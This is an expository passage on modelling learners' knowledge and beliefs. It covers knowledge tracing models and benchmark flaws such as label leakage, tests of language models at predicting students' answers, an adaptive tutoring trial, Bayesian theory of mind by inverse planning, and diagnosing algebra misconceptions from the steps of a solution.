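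*Self-attentive knowledge tracing* (SAKT), which Pandey and Karypis introduced in 2019, keeps no running state. To predict the answer to each new question, it processes that question together with the whole list of past answers. Gervet and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps.

1. The network represents the new question and each past answer as lists of numbers, and computes a similarity score between the question and each answer.
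2. It converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and takes the weighted average of the past answers.
3. It turns this average into a single number and passes it through σ to get the probability of success.

Suppose the new question is about adding fractions, and the learner has answered one question on adding fractions, one on multiplying them and one on telling the time, with similarity scores of 2, 1 and 0. The usual exponential conversion turns these scores into weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the prediction depends mostly on how she did with adding fractions. The weighted average corresponds to a knowledge state here, and it is different for every question. A later model, AKT, gives less weight to older answers and adds a difficulty for each question, as IRT does.

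### How large the neural gain was

Piech and colleagues reported that their network reached an AUC of 0.86 on the 2009 ASSISTments data, compared with 0.67 for standard BKT and 0.69 for the best published variant. On 1.4 million Khan Academy answers, the network reached 0.85, BKT reached 0.68, and a baseline that predicted each exercise's average success rate reached 0.63. Gains this large are rare in the field, and several groups investigated the reason.

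*How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) attributed 32 percent of the original gap between BKT and the network to a difference in scoring. BKT's published AUC of 0.69 was an average of separate AUCs for each skill, whereas the network's AUC was calculated from all predictions pooled together. Pooling gives a higher score because it also reflects how well a model predicts which skills are easier. Standard BKT reached 0.73 when scored on pooled predictions.

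Letting BKT forget raised its AUC to 0.83 and closed about half of the gap. This can help even if learners have forgotten nothing, because standard BKT has to treat a run of errors after several successes as slips, while a model with forgetting can follow recent performance down as well as up. Even a plain weighted average of past answers, with weights that halve about every five answers, predicted better than standard BKT.

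They also gave BKT an ability for each learner and a procedure that groups exercises into skills automatically. The full version scored 0.75 to the network's 0.76 on an engineering course, and 0.846 to its 0.836 on Spanish exercises. They concluded that the network had used regularities that standard BKT rules out, and had discovered no deep structure in learning. But they acknowledged that the network had one advantage, because it needed neither the expertise nor the separate fix for each weakness that BKT had required. *Back to the Basics* (2016) reported that extensions of IRT could also outperform the network.

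The data were also flawed. Gervet and colleagues report that Xiong and colleagues found duplicate rows in the ASSISTments file, and that Piech's group had misunderstood its format. On a version with about half as many answers, Gervet and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.757 for deep knowledge tracing and 0.759 for the extended BKT. Both scores were much lower than before but still nearly equal.

Gervet and colleagues then compared the approaches on nine data sets. The table shows the eight that identify individual questions.

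| Data set | Learners per question (median) | Answers per learner (median) | AUC, best logistic model | AUC, deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 2005 | 1 | 581 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006 | 4 | 1,373 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 10 | 32 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 22 | 59 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 90 | 489 | 0.714 | 0.770 |
| Engineering statics | 136 | 635 | 0.819 | 0.829 |
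| Squirrel AI | 137 | 154 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Spanish | 178 | 2,924 | 0.863 | 0.832 |

The network overfits when few learners have answered each question, learning accidents of the training data that don't recur. On Squirrel AI, a Chinese tutoring system, the logistic model led until the training data passed about a million answers. Spanish is an exception because its learners each gave thousands of answers. The network stopped improving there after about 1,000 answers per learner, while the logistic model's counts kept adding information.

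The large gap on ASSISTments 2017 is partly an artefact of repeated attempts at the same question. With first attempts only, it shrinks from 0.056 to 0.016. Some of the remaining gap comes from the order of the answers, since separate networks, each trained on a single skill, still beat the logistic model on this data set.

The finding about new learners may be more useful to a tutor, who can still act on an early estimate. On Squirrel AI, the network came close to its best performance after 10 answers from a learner, while the logistic model needed 60. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) revisits a related finding from 2021, that part of deep models' lead came from better predictions when students began practising a skill.

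On ASSISTments 2009, both kinds of model were miscalibrated, overestimating learners' chance of answering hard questions correctly and underestimating it for easy ones. Sorting the predictions by predicted probability didn't reveal this, and Gervet and colleagues know of no standard correction for it.

### Answers that leak into the prediction

Some high scores came from duplicated answers in the data. A question may need several skills, but most neural models take one skill per row, so researchers copy the learner's answer into a row for each skill. If a learner gets a question on fractions and percentages wrong, the log has two consecutive rows marked "wrong". A program that predicts row by row already has the first result when it predicts the second, so it can copy it.

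Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *pyKT*, found this *label leakage* in the published code of several well-known models. They scored ten models with the leakage, then removed it by predicting all the skills of a question at once and scored them again. Leakage raised AUC by an average of 0.131 on Algebra 2005, which has 1.36 skills per question, and by 0.084 on ASSISTments 2009, which has 1.20. On two data sets with barely more than one skill per question, it added less than 0.01. The largest increase was for SAINT, an attention-based model, which scored 0.905 on Algebra 2005 with leakage and 0.666 without.

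Once the leak was fixed, most of the newer models no longer beat deep knowledge tracing, the 2015 network. SAKT scored lower than deep knowledge tracing on six of seven data sets. AKT was the exception, scoring 0.009 to 0.034 higher than deep knowledge tracing on six of the seven. Its leads over its nearest rivals were largest where it could use the difficulty of individual questions.

Leakage can also harm training, because a model that has learned to copy answers does badly when there is no answer to copy. *Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2024) fixes this by adding a "masked" label alongside "right" and "wrong", so that a row can enter the model without revealing its answer.

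*An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports that researchers still mostly compare models by AUC and accuracy over a whole data set. It proposes comparing them separately on more and less predictable answers, because some apparent gains look more like noise than progress.

### Specialised models against language models

Language models could in principle predict students' answers without training on large answer logs, since they can process the text of the questions and have already learned much mathematics. Eedi, a school mathematics platform, tested this on its own data in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026). It trained specialised models on 512,000 answers from 12,800 students and tested them on 64,000 answers from 1,600 others. Both groups answered largely the same questions.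 Every model received at least ten of a student's earlier answers before its first prediction, then predicted whether each of the next 40 would be right.

The language models received the student's history and the text of each question in a prompt, and had to reply "Yes" or "No". Eedi's specialised model, SemKT, made its predictions without a language model, but used a small one beforehand to turn the text of questions and known misconceptions into numbers. The F1 score in the table is an average over right and wrong answers. For each kind, it combines the share of those answers that a model identified with the share of its predictions of that kind that were correct. Costs are for 100,000 students with 40 predictions each per year.

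| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Seconds per student | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemKT | 72.8% | 0.674 | 0.23 | $1.73 |
| SAKT | 72.7% | 0.669 | 0.10 | $0.75 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% | 0.650 | 0.09 | $0.68 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 0.592 | 1,599 | $11,991 |
| Base rate | 66.5% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.527 | 128 | $1,230 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 0.533 | 3,299 | $24,741 |
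| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 0.579 | 3.1 | $2,322 |
| Llama 1B, prompted only | 33.5% | 0.251 | 1,599 | $11,991 |

None of the language models that were only prompted beat the base rate on accuracy. But GPT-4o-mini's F1 score is well above both the base rate's and the 0.490 of random guessing, so its predictions contained some information about which answers would be wrong. It mainly predicted too many errors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that even with ten or more answers as input, the language models failed to capture that students usually answer correctly. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is wrong about how often students answer correctly on average or about the individual student, and "Yes" or "No" replies give no probabilities to calibrate.

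The prompted Llama's scores in the table are exactly those of a program that always predicts "wrong". It often failed to answer in the required format, and the test counted such replies as incorrect predictions, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it can estimate what students know. The paper describes its baseline as each question's average success rate, but always predicting "right" would produce the same accuracy of 66.5 percent and F1 of 0.400. A baseline that used each question's average would be harder to beat, and the specialised models' lead of about six points probably comes partly from information about which questions are hard.

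Training on Eedi's data seems to matter more than the type of model. After Eedi fine-tuned the same small Llama on student answers, its accuracy came within a point of deep knowledge tracing's. Ten years of new designs had raised the accuracy of the specialised models by one point.

The speeds differ partly because Eedi ran the open models on an ordinary four-processor machine without a graphics chip. GPT-4o-mini costs only about two cents per student per year, though cost still matters for a platform with many students.

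All four language models were small and are now old. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger one, GPT-5.4, on a related task. They prompted it to imitate each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. In mathematics, it had to predict which of four options the student had picked, which gives more evidence of a false belief than whether the answer was right. They compared it with language models trained first on many students' records and then on one student's own. The trained models matched the real person better in all three subjects. In chess, they correctly predicted 51 percent of a player's moves, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4. This supports the view that a general model needs data on the particular learner, but it doesn't show how the strongest current models would do on Eedi's task.

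### From better prediction to better teaching

A more accurate estimate is of little use to a tutor with a bad rule for acting on it. Gervet and colleagues suspect that this rule, or the division of the subject into skills, now often limits tutors more than the quality of the prediction does. Many systems pick exercises that are neither too hard nor too easy for the learner, without good evidence about which difficulty is best. Models with similar accuracy can also lead a tutor to choose very different exercises.

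Piech and colleagues proposed using the network to choose exercises. A program can try each possible next exercise on the network, calculate the expected knowledge state, and pick the exercise that leads to the best state. But they judged the resulting sequences by the network's own predictions, and this evaluation can't detect the network's mistakes about how people learn. Detecting them requires testing the sequences on real students.

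Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Of these, 20 explicitly estimated the learner's state, and 14 used the estimate to choose what to do next. Only nine did both and also had an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials, which was run during a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. The trial randomly assigned students to one of two sequences of practice problems. One sequence was fixed and went from easy to hard within each module, while the other adapted the difficulty to the student. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. Of the 1,047 students who took part, 770 met the criteria for the analysis.

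Students in this course rarely solved a programming problem on the first try, often because of a typing error, so BKT would have recorded repeated failures and never estimated that they had reached mastery. The adaptive program instead described each student in a module by three numbers: initial performance, highest attainable performance and learning speed.

1. A statistical model trained on a pilot study gave a first estimate from a survey and, where available, the student's work in earlier modules.
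2. The program kept many possible combinations of the three numbers, each with a probability, and updated the probabilities after each problem. The main evidence was a language model's count of serious attempts and its rating of the student's conversation with the chatbot.
3. It simulated many sequences of future problems at four levels of difficulty, found the one with the best predicted result, and set only its first problem. Then it updated and planned again.

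On a final exam without computers, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The standard error was 0.067, so the plausible range is from almost zero to about 0.28. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, though Chung conceded in an article carried by the Star-Telegram that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

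Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The Hechinger Report points out that all the students had volunteered, so the result may not apply to a compulsory class.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the knowledge estimate. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer on the platform and made more attempts. Statistically, these two measures of effort account for almost the whole effect, but this is weaker evidence than the exam result because students chose their own effort. The estimate may have helped mainly by keeping problems hard enough to hold students' attention without making them give up, and a rough estimate might do that as well as a precise one. The trial did not test a simpler rule for adapting problems, such as moving students up a level after each quick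 success. Chung and colleagues use simulations to support the value of the chat and coding evidence, but the exam compares only the complete adaptive system with a fixed sequence.

Researchers can separate such components by randomising them independently. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County Schools, varied whether students had AI support and, separately, whether they had to show mastery before moving on. It tested them a week later on both practised and unpractised material. Students with AI support moved more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately.

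## Bayesian theory of mind: inferring beliefs from actions

Knowledge tracing needs a learner who answers questions, but most people who could use help are doing something else, such as opening drawers, sawing planks or clicking through the wrong menu. A helper has to infer their beliefs from these actions. *Bayesian theory of mind* does this by finding the beliefs and goals that would best explain what a person does. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others.) *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed the underlying computation as an account of how people understand each other. It runs a model of planning backwards, from the actions to the beliefs and goals that produced them.

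### From belief to action

Suppose a man is looking for his keys, which are in either drawer A or drawer B. The model represents his behaviour as a cycle.

1. He sees part of the world. The kitchen is in view, but the insides of the drawers aren't.
2. He combines what he sees with what he believed before, and ends up with a probability for each place the keys might be.
3. He weighs what he wants against the effort of getting it, and picks an action that looks good given his belief.
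4. The action changes what he can see, and the cycle starts again.

The mathematical version of this cycle is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A Markov decision process describes someone who acts step by step, where the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken, and every action has some positive or negative value. "Partially observable" means that the person sees only some of the situation and has to act on a belief about the rest, which may be wrong. If the keys are in B and the man thinks they are in A, a POMDP predicts that he will go to A, while a model in which he can see everything predicts that he will go to B.

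People don't always pick the best action, even by their own lights, so the model makes the choice noisy. For a belief *b* and a goal *g*, the probability of action *a* is

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{\beta\, Q(a;\, b, g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, Q(a';\, b, g)}}$$

where *Q* is the value that someone with this belief and goal would expect from the action. The number *β* sets how reliably people choose the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the best. If opening the drawer where the man believes his keys are is worth 1 to him, opening the other is worth 0, and *β* is 2, he goes to the believed drawer with probability *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or 0.88.

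An observer who sees the action can then apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\, P(b, g).$$

The full model has two more factors, one for what the person can see from where they stand and one for how they revise their belief after seeing it.

### How much one action reveals

Someone moved the keys from A to B this morning. An observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the man missed this and still believes they are in A. He now reaches for A. He would do so with probability 0.88 if he had the false belief and 0.12 if he knew about the move, so the probability of the false belief rises to

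$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.88}{0.2 \times 0.88 + 0.8 \times 0.12} = \frac{0.176}{0.272} \approx 0.65.$$

A second reach for A raises the probability to 0.93 if the two reaches are independent. They would be if the phone rang before he opened the drawer and he chose again when he came back. If he had looked inside, he would no longer believe the keys were there, and if he was only resuming the first reach, the observer would learn nothing new from the second.

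The result depends heavily on *β*, because each reach multiplies the odds of the false belief by *e* to the power *β*.

| *β* | Chance of going to the believed drawer | False belief after one reach for A | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

An observer who assumes a *β* of 4 for a man whose true *β* is 1 will be 93 percent sure after one reach, but should be only 40 percent sure.

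So far the observer has known what the man wants. Suppose instead that the man is equally likely to want his keys or the scissors, and that he knows the scissors are in A. If he wants the scissors, he reaches for A with probability 0.88, whatever he believes about the keys. The chance that a man who knows about the move will reach for A is now (0.12 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.5, so one reach raises the probability of a false belief only to 0.31. As long as his goal stays the same, more reaches cannot raise it above one third, because wanting the scissors explains them equally well.

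His next action is more informative. If he opens A, leaves the scissors and goes to B, he probably wanted the keys. With the same choice probabilities for this step, the chance that he had at first believed the keys were in A rises to 0.51. The observer learns about his earlier belief from an action he took after he had given it up.

### Lunch trucks and human judgments

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's judgments about beliefs follow this model. In its animations, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks serve the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one from him. In one scenario he walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes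 back to the Korean one.

Viewers concluded that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck in the far spot. That truck never appears in the animation, so a rule such as "people want what they walk towards" can't produce this answer. The model infers it by elimination. Because the model penalizes every step, a student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. The detour makes sense for someone who prefers Mexican food and thought there was a fair chance of finding it.

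Sixteen people from MIT's subject pool rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed was in the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only a man's path and judged which of three food carts stood in which of three places. They knew which carts he preferred, and that either of his two favourites might be closed. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

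| Model | What he wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no beliefs or goals | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that leaves out false beliefs or the cost of walking infers a person's beliefs very poorly. It is also less accurate about what the person wants, because only a belief and a goal together can explain a detour.

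Two of these figures are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. The 0.91 for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back". Within a type, the model's predictions about desires didn't follow the ratings at all. For beliefs, a formula based on whether the student moved towards or away from each truck did about as well as the full model (0.77 against 0.78). That formula needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions mostly fell into two clumps, but its result still suggests that simple cues can predict the belief ratings well. The second experiment is better evidence for the planning model, because the cue formula did much worse there even with 48 newly fitted weights.

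The correlations measure how well the full model predicts what onlookers think the student believed. The student is a triangle on a screen whose path the experimenters chose, so there is no fact about what he believed. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their 78 scenarios because the path made no sense for a rational agent. That is reasonable in a test of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but the model wasn't tested on the cases where it should do worst.

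### Might, likely, certain, knows

People usually describe each other's beliefs in sentences like "she thinks it might be in the blue folder" or "he doesn't know the meeting moved", rather than as probabilities. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to judge such sentences.

A small language model first translates the sentence into a formula about the probability that the person assigns to a statement. Words such as "might" and "believes" each have a minimum probability, which the researchers fitted to human ratings: 0.20 for "might", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "certain". To know a statement, the person must believe it and it must be true.

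These definitions distinguish ignorance from false belief numerically. If the keys are in B, a man who gives A a probability of 0.9 has a false belief. A man who gives each drawer 0.5 is uncertain, because neither reaches 0.70. The observer needs her own probabilities for what the man believes, since she may be only 65 percent sure that he is 90 percent sure. To score a sentence, the program adds up the observer's probabilities for all the beliefs under which the sentence would be true, then adjusts the score so that a sentence with no evidence either way gets 0.5.

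The experiment used a puzzle game in which a player has to reach one of four gems. Some are behind locked doors, and the keys may be hidden in boxes. One group of people watched 20 animated games and wrote down what the player seemed to believe, which gave 469 usable sentences. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated a selection of sentences as the games went on. The correlation between the program's scores and their average ratings was 0.76, and it rose to 0.81 when the researchers corrected the translations by hand.

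Simpler versions also failed here. The correlation fell to 0.10 when the model assumed that the player already knew where the keys were. A version in which the player moved closer to the gem without planning to fetch a key first reached 0.58 for the player's current beliefs but 0.07 for the beliefs at the start of the game. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, reached at most 0.52, when it was given pictures, a written account of the game and other people's ratings as examples. It gave high scores to many claims that people found unlikely, so it seems to have given too little weight to evidence against a belief.

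In one game, the player walks away from box 3, and raters find it fairly plausible that she believes the box is empty. When she opens box 2, finds nothing and heads back towards box 3, ratings for "believes that box 3 is empty" fall. Ratings for "initially believed that box 3 was empty" also fall, but less sharply. She may have been sure that box 3 was empty and changed her mind, or she may only have thought box 2 was a better choice.

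### Letting a language model build the model

In all of this work, researchers decided by hand what the person could want, see and believe. That is feasible for trucks and boxes, but nobody can write a new model for every conversation an assistant has. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make these decisions instead. It takes a story and a question about somebody's state of mind, and works as follows.

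1. The language model lists what happened, in order, and proposes a minimal set of hidden variables, such as what the person saw and what they believe.
2. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, for instance how likely someone with a given belief would be to act as the person did.
3. Ordinary arithmetic combines these estimates by Bayes' rule.
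4. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another variable or goes back one step further in the story, and repeats the calculation.

In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The program's first model includes the roses, what she saw and what she believes, but leaves some doubt about whether she noticed the damage. Adding her action to the model reduces that doubt, because a florist who had noticed would be unlikely to use those roses.

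On five collections of such questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9 percent when GPT-4o made its estimates, while GPT-4o answering directly averaged 63.4 percent. Models that people had specified by hand scored 82.7 percent, so automating that step reduced accuracy only slightly. AutoToM needed more computation and was less accurate when it used every step of the story than when it chose the relevant ones.

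The weak spot is the rule for stopping. The program scores a candidate model by

$$U = -H - \alpha\,|M|,$$

where *H* is the entropy of the answer (a measure of how uncertain it is), |*M*| is the number of hidden variables, and *α* is the price of adding one. This favours models that give a confident answer, whether or not the answer is right. If the language model's probabilities are wrong in the same direction, the program can stop early with a confident mistake. In the final version of the paper, Zhang, Jin and colleagues report confidence estimates similar to people's. That is reassuring up to a point, but people can be overconfident too.

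A different division of labour appears in Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. There, researchers fix the structure of the model, and a very large language model supplies the choice rule: given a goal and a belief, how probable is each action? Large models know a lot about the world but haven't learned how people search this particular environment, and retraining them is costly. The researchers therefore trained a small model on 1,000 simulated videos of people moving around an apartment, and used the change in the small model to correct the large one:

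$$P(a) \propto P_{\text{large}}(a) \times \frac{P_{\text{small, trained}}(a)}{P_{\text{small, untrained}}(a)}.$$

Suppose the large model gives "open the cabinet" and "open the fridge" 0.5 each, and training raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.4 to 0.8, which lowered its probability for the fridge from 0.6 to 0.2. The factors are 2 for the cabinet and one third for the fridge, and the corrected probability of the cabinet is 0.86.

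The test consisted of 600 questions about videos of a simulated person looking for household objects. The system answered 81.3 percent correctly, compared with 76.7 percent for the best earlier method and 93.0 percent for people. Its accuracy stayed at about 80 percent when the setting changed from an apartment to ancient Egypt, outer space or a medieval castle. Without the correction, the same large model scored 69.4 percent. Most of the gain came from one type of question about goals, where accuracy rose from 21 to about 76 percent.

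Because the characters in these tests are invented or simulated, researchers can check inferred beliefs against a right answer, which the truck experiments lacked. But that answer is still not the belief of a real person.

### People who plan badly

The most common objection to Bayesian theory of mind is that people aren't rational planners. The noisy choice rule answers only part of this objection, because it allows for mistakes but treats them as random, and many aren't. Someone who has kept his keys in drawer A for ten years may reach for A twice in a row out of habit, even though he knows, if he stops to think, that they are now in B. The choice rule treats the two reaches as independent evidence and assigns a 93 percent probability to his believing that the keys are still in A, which he doesn't believe.

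Baker and colleagues reply that whether people act rationally depends on the activity. People have always had to walk to get food, and they may well do it efficiently. They also point out that people might *assume* others act rationally even where they don't, in which case the model would describe onlookers correctly and the person they are watching incorrectly. This defends the model as an account of how people interpret each other's actions, but it is not much help for a program meant to infer what its user believes, because the program would make the same mistake as the onlookers.

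For that purpose, the better reply is to model the bad planning. In the key example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the man is acting from habit and will go to A whatever he believes. One reach then raises the probability of a false belief to 0.37 instead of 0.65, and two raise it to 0.40 instead of 0.93. The second reach adds little evidence because habit would also produce it.

Models of *bounded planning* apply the same idea to longer tasks. A bounded planner looks a few steps ahead, acts on the best plan found so far, and then plans again. If a player walks into a dead end, an observer who assumes perfect planning has to conclude that she believed there was a way through, while one who assumes bounded planning can also infer that she may not have planned that far ahead. Ying and colleagues based their inference on an algorithm of this kind, which Zhi-Xuan and others published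 in 2020 for inferring the goals of bounded planners.

Making the model more realistic also makes each action weaker evidence of belief, because allowing for habits, short-sightedness and odd goals gives nearly any action several plausible explanations. Beck and Chang ran into the same problem with Bayesian knowledge tracing, and the solution is similar, which is to collect data that distinguish between the explanations. An observer who has watched the man on days when the keys lay in plain view knows how often he reaches for A out of habit, and can use that rate on days when she doesn't know what he believes. An assistant that meets a user for the first time has no such record, so it should treat its conclusions as tentative.

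### Too many possible beliefs

Bayesian inference can only identify beliefs that the modeler has listed as possibilities. Listing them is easy in a laboratory. In the first truck experiment, the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, and the raters saw the same three options. Outside the laboratory, the modeler may leave out the right explanation. For example, the man at drawer A may be looking for a note he wrote about where he put the keys. To apply inverse planning to algebra, with each line of a solution as an action, the modeler has to list every wrong rule that a student might be following.

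AutoToM has a language model propose the hypotheses, which is probably the most useful thing that language models have added to the approach. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the program sometimes suggests hypotheses unrelated to the question, estimates probabilities badly when several hypotheses are similar, and can overlook a variable that matters. The tests are also easier than real situations, because a multiple-choice question supplies the beliefs to compare.

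Even with a complete list, the calculation quickly becomes very large. Twenty facts that can each be true or false make more than a million possible worlds. A belief assigns a probability to each world, and the observer has to work out what a person would do under each candidate belief. Exact planning in a POMDP is intractable in general. Baker and colleagues point out that approximate methods can handle millions of states, and that human observers needn't consider all combinations at once. An observer might start with a rough guess at the person's beliefs, use it to infer the person's goals, and then use the goals to improve the guess.

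Ying and colleagues limited the number of beliefs to check by dividing each possible belief into three equal units of probability and distributing these over the possible worlds. With 20 worlds, this gives 1,540 beliefs, whereas ten units would give about 20 million. With three units, a statement can only have a probability of 0, a third, two thirds or 1, or of a half once the player has ruled something out. None of these falls between 0.70 and 0.95, the cut-offs for "likely" and "certain", so the program can't distinguish a player who thinks something likely from one who is certain of it. To save more time, the researchers estimated the value of an action by averaging the shortest routes across the worlds that the player considers possible. This in effect assumes that all doubt will be gone after the next step, so the estimate includes no value for finding something out.

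Many situations may not call for probabilities. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) has a language model keep a step-by-step record of what is true, what each character has seen and what each character therefore believes. The updates follow fixed rules: a change alters a character's belief only if they observe it, and a message affects only the people it reaches. The program then picks the answer that fits the record. On the five collections that AutoToM was tested on, this method scored 95.9 percent with Claude Opus, 13.5 points above AutoToM. GPT-5.4, asked directly, scored 72.6 percent. The method also works with a small model, raising the open model Qwen3-14B from 45.9 to 95.0 percent.

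On these tests, then, carefully tracking what each character witnessed helped more than Bayesian inference. The stories mostly state who was in the room and who heard what, and the characters' beliefs follow from that. In the food-truck experiment, by contrast, nobody told the viewers what the student expected to find behind the building, so they had to infer it from the detour he was willing to make. An assistant often has to infer what its users know, too, because it can keep a perfect record of what it has told them but has no record of what they read last week or heard from a colleague.

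## Diagnosing misconceptions from the steps of a solution

When someone solves an equation on paper, each line records how they chose to change the line before it. The final answer shows only whether something went wrong, but the lines can also show whether the person broke a rule of algebra, miscalculated, or took a step that led nowhere. Anna Rafferty, Thomas Griffiths and several colleagues have used inverse planning to interpret such records of actions.

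### Algebra as planning

In *Interpreting freeform equation solving*, Rafferty and Griffiths (2015) treat each equation as a state and each change to it as an action. The learner can move a term to the other side, divide by a coefficient, multiply by a constant, combine two terms, multiply out a bracket, or stop. Stopping at a line such as *x* = 4 earns a reward, stopping anywhere else brings a penalty, and each step slightly reduces the total reward. A good planner therefore takes a short route to the solution.

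Six parameters describe the learner. Some examples below come from the slides for a later paper, *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, by Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2016).

| Skill | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving terms | The sign stays the same | 2*x* + 3 = 6 → 2*x* = 6 + 3 |
| Dividing | The learner multiplies instead | 5*x* = 1 → *x* = 5 |
| Distributing | Only the first term gets multiplied | 3(2 + 5*x*) → 6 + 5*x* |
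| Combining terms | The learner adds unlike terms | 1 + 3*x* → 4*x* |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong | 1 + 5.9*x* + 3.2*x* → 1 + 8.1*x* |
| Planning | The step is correct but unhelpful | 3*x* + 5*x* + 4 = 2 → 3*x* + 4 = −5*x* + 2 |

The first four are mal-rules. Earlier research had found that learners often follow a mal-rule on one problem and not on the next, so three of the four have an error rate between 0 and 1. The other, combining unlike terms, is a yes-or-no parameter. Arithmetic also has an error rate. Planning is represented by *β* from the noisy choice rule, with a separate estimate for each learner. A program that only checked whether each line was correct would accept the last example, even though the learner has made the equation harder to solve.

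For a learner with parameters *θ*, the probability of a whole solution is

$$P(\text{solution} \mid \theta) = \prod_i \sum_a P(a \mid \text{line}_i, \theta)\; P(\text{line}_{i+1} \mid \text{line}_i, a, \theta).$$

The first factor is the chance that this learner would choose action *a*, and the second is the chance that the action, given her error rates, would produce the line she wrote. The program sums their product over all the actions because it has the lines she wrote but not the actions she intended. Learners also skip lines. A learner who goes straight from 2*x* + 3 = 6 to 2*x* = 9 has probably moved the 3 without changing its sign and then added. When no single action can explain a line, the program tries sequences of actions.

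### One wrong step

Suppose a learner expands 3(2 + 5*x*) to 6 + 5*x* instead of 6 + 15*x*. She may have multiplied only the first term, or tried to multiply both and got 3 × 5 wrong.

The prior favours competence. For each error rate, Rafferty and Griffiths use a Beta(1, 3) distribution, which gives low rates more probability than high ones and has an average of 0.25. For this example, assume also that she gets one product in ten wrong, and that a wrong product is equally likely to be any of ten numbers. Both explanations require her to get 3 × 2 right, so that factor cancels, and the probability that she followed the mal-rule is

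$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.97.$$

If she got three products in ten wrong, it would still be 0.92, because an arithmetic slip could have produced many numbers and the mal-rule predicts only this one.

The step is much weaker evidence about her habits. It raises her expected rate of distributive errors from 0.25 to 0.39, and four such steps in a row would raise it to 0.62. If she had multiplied out the bracket correctly, the rate would have dropped to 0.20. Her estimated error rates for moving, dividing and combining terms don't change, because she did none of those things.

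With six parameters, the program can't calculate the posterior exactly, so it uses sampling to approximate it. It starts from one set of values and repeatedly proposes a random change. It always accepts a change that increases the prior times the likelihood, and it accepts other changes less often the more they reduce that product. Over many rounds, the share of time it spends near any set of values approaches the posterior probability of those values. The spread of the samples shows how uncertain the diagnosis is, and it stays wide for a learner who has encountered only a few brackets.

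### Checking the diagnosis

The first tests used simulated learners, whose true parameters are known. Rafferty and Griffiths, in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, recovered five of the six parameters with a median error below 0.1. The sixth, planning, was harder to estimate, with a median error below 0.25. With real people, the program could interpret over 98 percent of the steps, but this means only that it found some explanation for each one. Its estimates of arithmetic skill also correlated with scores on a separate arithmetic worksheet, which is a better check of the program.

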